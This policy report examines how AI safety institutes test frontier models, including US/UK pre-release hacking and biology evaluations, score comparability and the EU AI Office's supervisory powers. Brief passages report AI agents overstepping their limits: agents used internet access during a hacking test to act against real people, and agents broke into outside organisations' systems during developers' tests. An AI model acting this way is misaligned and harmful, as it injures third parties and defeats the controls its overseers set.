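- tests of AI agents, though many of the practices apply to them too;
- tests of safeguards, which check whether users can get around a model's restrictions;
- tests of behavioural tendencies, such as how often a model deceives its users;
- human-uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help than with, say, an internet search;
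- tests that need experts to judge whether a model performs at a professional level.

These exclusions cover most of what members tested together in 2025 and some of the evidence a government would most want before a release. A model may score well on biology questions without giving a novice much practical help, and an uplift study measures that help more directly.

The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret test results, although the members planned in 2024 to work on this. Leaving it out probably made agreement easier, since members with different views on AI regulation can still agree that evaluators should keep logs.

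### The members' papers on open questions

Individual institutes wrote about the questions left open in February. These papers give their authors' views and are not joint guidance.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with complete products, in which a company has added its own data, tools and filters to a model. A customer service system that invents a refund policy may cost the company money, whereas an invented historical fact from a chatbot is a nuisance. The institute advises evaluators to reproduce the conditions in which people will use the product.

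It also shows how the choice of measure can change a result. For an agent with a fixed procedure, an evaluator might check that it used the right tools in the right order. For a more independent agent, checking whether it reached the goal, such as updating the correct file, makes more sense. An agent that updated the file by an unexpected route would fail the first check and pass the second.

The Singaporean institute sees no universal pass mark for such systems. It suggests naming some failures that are never acceptable and otherwise judging a system against its earlier versions, similar products or human performance. It lists the comparability of results as an unsolved problem and calls for shared reporting standards.

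The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be open by default, stating a test's purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and limits, and any conflict of interest. It also recommends that they withhold dangerous content, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers training models on them.

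The paper illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% range is 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. But if both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison might still show a difference between them.

The Canadian institute suggests three levels of disclosure, one for the public, one for trusted bodies such as governments, and one for the developer. Sensitive findings could go to members of the Network through secure channels. This would let institutes compare results on secret tests, which they cannot do through public reports. The Network has not announced any such arrangement.

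France's institute wrote about limited resources. According to the AI Security Institute, the French guidance recommends first asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. This should save money, but institutes that advise on different decisions will run different tests. The Canadian paper refers to a fourth contribution, from the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, on the risks that an evaluation addresses.

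### Guidance since July 2026

The Network does not appear to have published a second best-practice document, on agents or any other subject, by early December 2026.

NIST has moved faster, releasing another draft, NIST AI 200-2, in August 2026. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". Tests designed for one organisation may be more useful to it, but they will be harder to compare with anyone else's.

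NIST has also started a programme that takes nearly the opposite approach. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, it tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that process images as well as text. When one body tests every model on the same hidden data, differences between institutes cannot affect the ranking. But other institutes would have to trust NIST's results unless it let them repeat the test on the hidden data.

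## Tests of unreleased models by the American and British institutes

In late 2024 the American and British institutes each tested two commercial models before their release. These tests could have shown whether two institutes would get the same results, but the institutes used different tasks. In July 2026 they tested a third model together and published a single set of scores. For the leading closed models of 2026, only the British institute appears to have published results of its own.

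### Who tested what in 2024

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI. They started with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that October. In November the institutes, then called US AISI and UK AISI, published a detailed report on it (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A month later, they published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

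Both institutes turned the models into agents in much the same way. Their software gave the model a task, ran the command it proposed, showed it the result and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of steps. The institutes used the same temperature, and in their main results they counted a hacking task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. These shared choices removed some of the differences in method that later affected scores in the Network's exercises.

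The tasks themselves were different. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the Claude exercise "parallel" testing.

| Subject | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 40 public tasks (Cybench) | 47 tasks, 32 of them private |
| Biology | Public multiple-choice questions (LAB-Bench) | Tested, but results unpublished |
| Software and AI development | Nine public machine learning tasks | 14 groups of tasks, some private |
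| Safeguards (Claude only) | Public set of harmful requests | Separate tests |

Dividing the work like this covered more ground in the short time before release, but scores on the same subject could then differ widely for reasons unrelated to the model. In machine learning, o1 scored 48% in the American tests and 2% in the British ones. The American institute gave partial credit, on a scale from a simple starting solution (0%) to the best human result (100%). The British institute used different tasks and counted an attempt as a success only if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A model that usually gets halfway would do reasonably well under the American rule but fail almost everything under the British one.

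### Opposite rankings of the same two models

The institutes' scores cannot be compared directly, but both institutes used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reference when they tested o1, so readers can check whether they ranked the two models in the same order.

| Hacking tasks | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American institute, 40 tasks | 45% | 35% | +10 points |
| British institute, easiest level | 79% | 90% | −11 points |

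The two institutes' results differed, but the tests were small. The American institute gave standard errors of 8.0 points for o1 and 7.6 for Claude. The British percentages match 23 and 26 successes if there were 29 tasks, as there were at this level in the earlier Claude test. That implies standard errors of about 7.5 and 5.7 points. The leads measured by the two institutes differ by 21 points, with a combined expanded uncertainty of about 29 points. The metrologists' formula gives an agreement score of about 0.7, which counts as agreement.

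In the American institute's tests, o1 solved 18 Cybench tasks, including every task that any other model solved. Claude solved 14, so the two models differed on four tasks, all in o1's favour. If the models were equally good, a split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight. The British institute did not publish full results for each task, so outsiders cannot make the same paired comparison with its figures.

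The rankings may also differ because the institutes tested different skills. The three Cybench tasks that only o1 solved were all cryptography puzzles, whereas the British tasks concentrated on finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking networks and controlling operating systems. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools. Both institutes adjusted their agents to help it, and the rankings may differ because one did this better than the other. To find out why they differed, each institute would have had to run some of the other's tasks. The British institute could easily have run Cybench, which was public, and it did so in the Network's third exercise a few months later.

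The report gives two success rates for o1 on the British tasks at the next level of difficulty, 46% in the summary and 36% in the main text. The 46% figure is probably right, because there were 13 tasks and six successes would give 46%, while no whole number of successes would give 36%.

### The American institute's second look at Claude

The o1 exercise also gave the American institute a second set of Cybench results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a month after the first. The number of tasks solved rose from 13 to 14, and the average success rate per attempt from 26.5% to 29.8%.

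Chance could explain some of this, but the set-up had probably changed as well. On one task, called "back-to-the-past", all four models that the institute retested did better the second time. Three of them, including Claude, succeeded in all ten attempts, up from between four and seven. The institute also reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service this time, while its first test used a pre-release version.

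A change of about three points is small next to the 21-point gap between the two institutes' comparisons, but it appeared when one institute ran the same benchmark on what was supposed to be the same model. Two institutes with different teams and set-ups should expect differences at least this large.

### Kimi K3 and the models of 2026

The clearest recent case of joint testing is the assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release but before anyone could download its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one set of scores under both institutes' names.

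| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 known flaws in browser software | 32% | 24% | Higher |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking. In the simulated network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven of ten. The gap between one and six successes suggests a real difference, but if the models were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time.

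The assessment does not say which institute ran which test. If both ran the same test, the published figures combine their results. The institutes report joint findings on Kimi K3, but readers cannot tell whether they would have got the same scores separately. The institutes also ran fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted.

AISI wrote in July that it planned to run its own hacking tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were available. Its publications up to late October did not include the results.

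Closed models offer even less to compare. In the spring of 2026 the British institute published results on the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the American institute does not appear to have published comparable results. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, do not necessarily include the institutes' results. OpenAI's system card for o1, for example, mentions the two institutes' tests but leaves out the results.

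Computing budgets have also become a larger source of differences. In the 2024 tests, the American institute stopped each Cybench attempt after 100 messages. Halving that limit would have lowered Claude's success rate by less than one point, but o1 kept solving more tasks as it used more messages. The Kimi K3 test allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the standard limit in the Network's third exercise. In July 2026 AISI reported that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. Two institutes with different budgets could therefore disagree about both.

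### Access decides which model an institute tests

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share models. It has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on a voluntary basis and has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The American institute has agreements with all four companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and have since been renegotiated, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026).

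In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. The US government reversed its decision within weeks, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

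While the request was in force, the institutes could not have compared results on these models before release, even if they had agreed on methods. Most other members of the Network have no comparable arrangements with the main developers, so they can test a closed model only after its release, when it may have changed. The version of o1 that the institutes tested in 2024 lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version, and they warned that other versions might perform differently. If a third institute had tested the public version and got a lower score, nobody could have known whether the difference came from the model or from how the institute tested it.

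Special access can affect test results even after a model is released. For the Kimi K3 comparison, the two institutes tested American closed models with their safeguards turned off so that refusals would not lower the scores. An institute with only the public versions could not have done this. A company can also give two institutes different amounts of time to test a model. The British institute said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time available, and a longer test might have produced a higher score.

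Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. The security review that the US government planned in August 2026 covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

Sometimes an institute has to change its tests because of an incident in its own testing. In August 2026 the British institute disclosed that agents had used internet access during a hacking test to act against real people, and it paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute tightened controls on internet access before resuming most of its work at the end of September. The old set-up gave agents the same tools an attacker would have. The new restrictions are sensible, but they could lower scores. Later results would then be harder to compare with earlier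 ones, or with those of an institute that allows more access.

### Secrecy and sharing

The institutes have good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers choose which model to use and for what. Publishing the test questions would let developers train models on them. Companies might also stop sharing unreleased models if they feared leaks. With its September request, the White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

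Secrecy, however, makes it hard to check whether the institutes' results are consistent. On the American institute's questions about DNA and protein sequences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse than human experts when it had no extra tools, but slightly better when it had simple programming tools. An institute that omitted the tools would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same questions. The British institute also tested Claude and o1 on biology but did not publish its findings, so outsiders do not know whether they supported the American ones.

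Institutes could still share results privately, as the Canadian institute has suggested. For a paired comparison, they could exchange a list of passes and failures that identifies tasks by number, which would reveal little to anyone who intercepted it. But they would also have to share the tasks themselves. That is easier for Britain and the United States, which have long exchanged intelligence, than for ten governments.

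Public tasks would be enough for much of this checking. The institutes could use a small public set for the extra run with agreed settings, suggested earlier, and keep their other tests secret. Some models may have been trained on the public tasks, which would make their scores poor measures of ability. But this would affect both institutes' scores in much the same way, so a large difference between them would still suggest that the institutes had run the test differently.

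## The European AI Office as a central evaluator

The European Union's AI Office can demand access to general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and power many products. It has had this power since August 2026, and developers that refuse risk a fine. The British institute, by contrast, needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. No network of national regulators supervised general-purpose models before the AI Office did, so the EU began supervising them through a central body.

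### Central from the beginning

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it expected national authorities to enforce nearly all of it, with a board to coordinate them. The proposal had no rules on general-purpose models, but lawmakers added them during the negotiations, which ended in December 2023. The Parliament had wanted an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, similar to an EU agency. The final law relies instead on an office that the Commission set up inside one of its own departments in January 2024.

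Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. This is direct supervision, one of the five steps described earlier, and the Commission has a similar role in large competition cases. Because the Commission acts itself instead of delegating to an agency, the Meroni doctrine is much less of an obstacle.

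Each national government has one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Office must consult the board before it evaluates a model, but the board cannot block the evaluation. ACER, by contrast, needs the votes of two thirds of the national regulators to impose a grid method.

### Who supervises models and who supervises products

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are the products that companies build with those models. If a company in Lyon uses another firm's model in a tool that sorts job applications, the AI Office supervises the model and the French authorities supervise the tool. If the model's developer sells its own tool for sorting applications, the Office supervises both the model and that tool.

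The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the Office's supervision in July 2026 to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, and to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some systems based on a developer's own model, such as those in medical devices and critical infrastructure. If a national authority suspects that a system under the Office's supervision breaks the law, it can ask the Office to investigate. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines.

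### Information, access and fines

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the July 2026 amendments left the Commission's powers over models unchanged. The detailed rules on access took effect a few days after those powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| Date | What applies |
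|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models, obtain access, demand changes and impose fines |
| 10 August 2026 | Detailed rules on access, outside experts and fine proceedings |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the Commission to assess whether the AI Office needs more powers or resources |
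| 2 August 2029 | Deadline for the Commission to assess whether an EU agency is needed |

In a hypothetical case that combines these powers, a developer reports that its new model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks. Experts on the Office's scientific panel test the public version on similar tasks, find that it solves 45%, and suspect that the developer's elicitation was poor. They send the Office a formal alert. The Office informs the board, and the Commission asks the developer for its instructions, settings and logs by a fixed date.

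If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model itself. It can also test models to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the Commission may demand, which can include the model's weights, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and capacity, and the developer must not impose limits that seriously hamper the test. These rules should prevent faults like the one where the cloud service cut off long answers. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see the test questions.

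If the test confirms a serious risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request or refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

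The Act sets no score above which a model is too dangerous. It keeps judgements consistent across 27 countries by having one institution decide. Developers may still struggle to predict those decisions, and telecoms regulators fear that a Commission veto with vague criteria would cause them the same problem.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Developers still do most of the testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how they can meet their duties. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluations of models with systemic risk to have three qualities.

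| Quality | Meaning | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is not due to a flaw in the test | Software marks correct answers wrong |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test | Short puzzles reveal little about attacks on a real network |
| Reproducibility | Others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | The evaluator did not record the instructions |

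The chapter also asks for good elicitation and qualified testers. Developers must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

These requirements are sensible, but they apply to each developer's tests separately. The Code largely leaves the choice of tasks to developers, so two developers can run valid, reproducible tests whose scores are not comparable.

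Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way. The July 2026 amendments describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", so signing does not prove that a company complies with the law. But developers can rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

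### Experts, contractors and staff

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* reports that the experts' two-year terms began in June 2026. Besides sending alerts, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

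The European Commission can hire outside experts to carry out evaluations. It can appoint members of the panel directly, choose others after an open call, or use public procurement. It has put technical help with AI safety out to tender, and one part of the contract covers the evaluation of agents.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the past 12 months. This is a reasonable precaution, but it may count against some of the best candidates, because outside evaluators often learn to test advanced models by working for the companies that make them.

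The Office's team is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluations. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported a total of 71 people when the unit for regulation and compliance was included, and said the Commission expected to add about 40 posts across both units in 2027. By comparison, ACER has more than 100 staff, although national regulators still do most of the work in its field.

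### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more than 30 companies received requests. Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

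AI agents have broken into the systems of outside organisations during developers' own tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents after deciding that the documents the companies had provided voluntarily were not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

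In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have used these powers, fined a developer or published an evaluation of its own by early December. Four months is a short time for such cases, especially as the Office must request information before it can test whether a developer complies.

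The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports that lawyers therefore question how far the Commission's powers cover accidents during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

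The answer may depend on whether the model was already on sale. The rules on fine proceedings allow the Commission to keep a model off the market in an emergency if there is initial evidence of an infringement, so it apparently expects to be able to act before some releases. But the British institute has tested several models before release by agreement. The Office's stronger powers may apply later in a model's life, when a dangerous ability is harder to contain.

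### The case for central supervision and the objections

The Act's preamble justifies central supervision as a way to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Few people can test the most advanced models well, and 27 national authorities would have to compete to hire them. The same model is also available throughout the EU, so separate national tests would repeat much of the work and might give different results. The 2026 amendments add that systems closely tied to these models have wide reach and impact, and that supervising the systems and models in one place is more coherent. These arguments resemble the case for having ESMA supervise credit rating agencies, and they are at least as convincing for AI.

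Critics doubt that the Office has enough expertise to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was not at the level he would like. The amended Act promises the Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process. Central supervision makes this shortage more serious because no national authority can evaluate a model under the Act in the Office's place.

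The Office is also not independent of the Commission. In law, any reference to the Office means the Commission. The commissioners who oversee AI enforcement also negotiate with Washington and try to make European companies more competitive. Uuk's newsletter reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, partly because doing so could cause economic and geopolitical harm. In the 1990s, German officials complained that similar political considerations affected competition enforcement. Restricting a leading American model would be a major political decision, and companies and governments could reasonably ask whether the test results had determined it.

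An EU agency would not necessarily be free of political influence. National regulators on the board of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) have had their own reasons to be lenient, and an agency would have less discretion than the Commission. Publishing the AI Office's technical findings separately from the Commission's decision would help outsiders tell the measurements from the political judgments, but the AI Act does not require this for models.

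The third objection is that the Office learns about most models from their developers' test reports, so it may miss a problem that a developer has overlooked or played down. This is partly unavoidable, since a few dozen people cannot test every new version of every model. Spot checks would be a practical compromise. If the Office repeated even a few of a developer's tests each year without revealing in advance which ones, developers would have more reason to report carefully. However, Article 92 may make routine checks difficult, because it allows the Office to evaluate a model only when it has insufficient information or needs to investigate a systemic risk.

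### A regulator among ordinary members

The Office has no special authority outside the EU. It is an ordinary member of the Network and helped run the cybersecurity tests in the third joint exercise. It cannot require other members to adopt the Code's standards, and the Network's guidance does not bind it.

Being both a regulator and a member of the network could help the Office. It can try out methods with other institutes before relying on them in a legal case, where the developer's lawyers will look for faults. If another member publishes a worrying result, the Office can require the developer to provide details, which most other members could only ask it to share voluntarily.

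But the Office's legal role may make sharing harder. The Commission must keep information it obtains under the Act confidential. The Act allows it to exchange this information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality agreements, but most institutes in the Network are not regulators. The Office might therefore have the task-by-task results needed for a paired comparison but be unable to send them to the institutes in London or Singapore. Developers may also hesitate to give other institutes information that could reach a body that can fine them.

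INESIA, France's institute in the Network, brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model under the AI Act. France and the Commission do not appear to have published an agreement on how INESIA and the Office divide their work or share results. In the autumn, Virkkunen called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies.

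The amended Act lets the Office borrow experts from national authorities to evaluate AI systems, if those authorities agree. The Act has no equivalent provision for models, although a national institute might qualify as an independent expert. If France's INESIA qualified, it could test a model with access that it could not get on its own. Developers might then see INESIA as part of the regulator and become less willing to cooperate voluntarily. German interest groups fear this will happen to their country's new institute.

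## Whether AI evaluators are likely to follow the European path

The European cases suggest an argument about where the Network is heading:

1. A network without powers leaves differences between its members.
2. The differences become costly to companies or governments.
3. Someone wants a central body and is able to create one.
4. A crisis or a planned reform supplies the occasion.

If all four conditions hold for AI evaluation, it will probably move to a central body too, though even in Europe they did not guarantee this. In telecoms, the regulators differed, companies complained, the Commission wanted an authority, and a review of the law gave it an opening. But the Commission could only propose an authority, and governments refused. It is even harder to see who could create one for AI evaluation.

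### Differences that cost little so far

The Network has left many differences in place. Its guidance lets each evaluator choose the settings, and its members have rarely compared scores. The American institute stayed out of the third joint test, but it hosted the San Diego meeting and wrote the draft behind much of the Network's guidance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is therefore too harsh in calling the Network's coordination "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing.

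Measurement laboratories are the best counterexample to the first premise. They have no authority over one another, yet they agree on most measurements and know where they disagree. But their customers need other countries to accept their certificates, and AI institutes have no such customers. The premise therefore seems right about the Network as it is now, though not about networks in general.

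The differences between institutes have not yet caused serious problems. Grid operators could not hold an auction until they agreed on a capacity figure. By contrast, in most of the Network's countries a company can release a model whatever the national institute concludes, so it loses little if two institutes report different scores.

That would change if governments made a model's release depend on tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a future step in which regulators use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models. If all ten members did this, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model, the model would have a 40% chance of failing at least one member's test (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). Its developer would have a strong reason to ask for a single test that all ten governments accept.

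### Few developers and few experts

In some ways, the practical case for a central evaluator is stronger for AI than it was in the European sectors. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on the five to ten largest companies, whereas securities regulators supervise thousands of firms. Developers also sell the same model everywhere. A national regulator may know its own country's broadband networks and power lines best, but the Kenyan and Japanese institutes can add little to what the American institute knows about a model, except on local languages, laws and how people use it.

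Experts are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that the American one has far fewer resources. Ten institutes the size of the British one would need over 1,000 technical staff, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Each institute also needs access to the model and time with the developer's engineers, and Belfield notes that developers dislike going through this repeatedly.

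A central body would be useful for these reasons, but someone would still need the power to set one up. The EU could centralise supervision of general-purpose models from the start because it already had lawmakers, an executive and a court.

### Nobody in the Commission's place

When the Commission was dissatisfied with a European network, it could propose a law that, once adopted, bound even the governments that had voted against it. The Network's ten members are spread over five continents and have no such procedure, so a government that dislikes an international agency can stay out of it.

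The institutes also have no shared law to apply. Germany's telecoms regulator had to explain its higher call charges because it was applying the same EU rules as its neighbours. If one AI institute finds a score of 60% on a hacking test alarming and another does not, neither has departed from a shared rule. Governments would have to agree on rules before a central body could apply them consistently.

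The EU's courts probably also made agencies easier for governments to accept. Germany challenged ACER's method for calculating grid capacity in court and eventually won. Without a court, governments would have to trust an AI agency to stay within its mandate, and they would probably demand vetoes instead.

Inequality among the members is another obstacle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the ten institutes did in the three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but Singapore ran them and the scoring used Singapore's instruments. Canada is a rich country, so income cannot fully explain these differences, and the documents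 do not show whether either institute chose its role.

Smaller members would gain most from a central body, since it could run tests they cannot. But the British and American institutes would have to supply much of its expertise and give up some control over their most sensitive work. A test of hacking or biological weapons skills can reveal which threats a government fears and how well it can detect them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) weighs the opportunities and risks of sharing such information with the other members. European securities and telecoms regulators handled business secrets, but rarely secrets of this kind.

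### What Washington wants

The United States is the member best placed to create a central body, because the companies behind the leading closed models are American, but it shows little interest in a neutral one. According to NIST, the American institute takes part in the Network to advocate US interests and further practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would put American best practices and values into its approach to AI and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that President Trump, at a summit of Pacific Rim countries in November, vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

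American policy can change quickly. The White House asked for new models to be kept from the British institute, then dropped the request within weeks, and a later administration might want an international agency. Even without such an agency, the American institute could become a centre for the network. Other members already rely on its draft guidance, and they might adopt its tests too.

The competition network is the nearest European parallel, since one of its members, the Commission, is a powerful enforcer. But the Commission acts under laws that the member states helped adopt, and companies and governments can challenge its decisions in court. Adopting American methods would make the other AI institutes' evaluations more consistent, but they would have no comparable protection if Washington revised its tests to suit American companies.

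### China outside the Network

No Chinese body belongs to the Network, although Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. Separately, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI in September 2026 and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments use different names for the subject, which the White House calls "super intelligence".

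Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but he warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In China's more general account of the September talks, President Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced a joint test of a model.

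Exchanging methods would still be worthwhile. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers it one of the most valuable possible results of the talks, especially for tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that worries about intent, access, verification and security will make any such discussion fragile. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also describe considerable mistrust.

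The two countries would have to exchange tasks and scores to find out whether their results agree. They could start with harmless public tasks and an open-weight model, which would reveal few secrets. Sharing more would be difficult while both treat AI as a contest.

A central body that grew out of the Network would therefore probably leave out China. It could still download and test Chinese open-weight models, but it could not see a closed Chinese model before release or ask the developer how it was trained. A body that included China would need a new agreement, and its powers would probably be weaker.

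### Would a crisis bring them together?

A serious AI accident could change what governments will accept, as the collapse of Lehman Brothers did for securities supervision. But it might first lead governments to diverge, as the short-selling restrictions of 2008 and the White House's request of September 2026 suggest.

A common body can still follow a divided first reaction, as ESMA did when it opened a little over two years after the collapse. But the de Larosière group could give its plan to institutions that knew how to turn it into law, and the AI institutes have no equivalent institutions. After an accident, governments would more likely strengthen their own institutes first, or give them legal powers at home. That might make the institutes better evaluators but also give each government more to lose from an international agency.

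The whole Network is therefore unlikely to follow the European path in the next few years, though it could still become more consistent in other ways.

### Five designs

| Design | Method | Results | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present network | Shared advice that leaves many choices open | Members rarely compare them | Each government decides |
| Regular blind comparisons with a small secretariat | Common protocol for the comparison | Members compare and publish them | Each government decides |
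| Mutual recognition | Institutes may differ if their results agree | One result serves several countries | Each government decides |
| Lead institute for each risk | One method for each risk | One result, with no check unless someone repeats the test | Each government decides, but the lead's view carries weight |
| Treaty-based agency | Agency can set it | Agency tests models or checks national tests | Agency decides, if the treaty allows it |

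Members favour the present network, at least in public, and have moved its focus towards measurement. The network costs little and has already produced guidance. But if members want evidence that their scores agree, they will have to run the same tests again, as three of them did in 2024.

#### Blind comparisons

Regular comparisons would use an adapted version of the metrologists' system. A secretariat would choose an open-weight model, fix the version and the tasks, and set a deadline. Each institute would submit its score, its uncertainty and its result for every task without seeing anyone else's. The secretariat would publish these first results before letting the institutes look for faults together.

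The secretariat could also test the institutes' checks. For example, it could serve the model to all of them through a connection that sometimes cuts off long answers, and see which ones notice. FESCO managed with a secretariat of five, so the secretariat need not be large.

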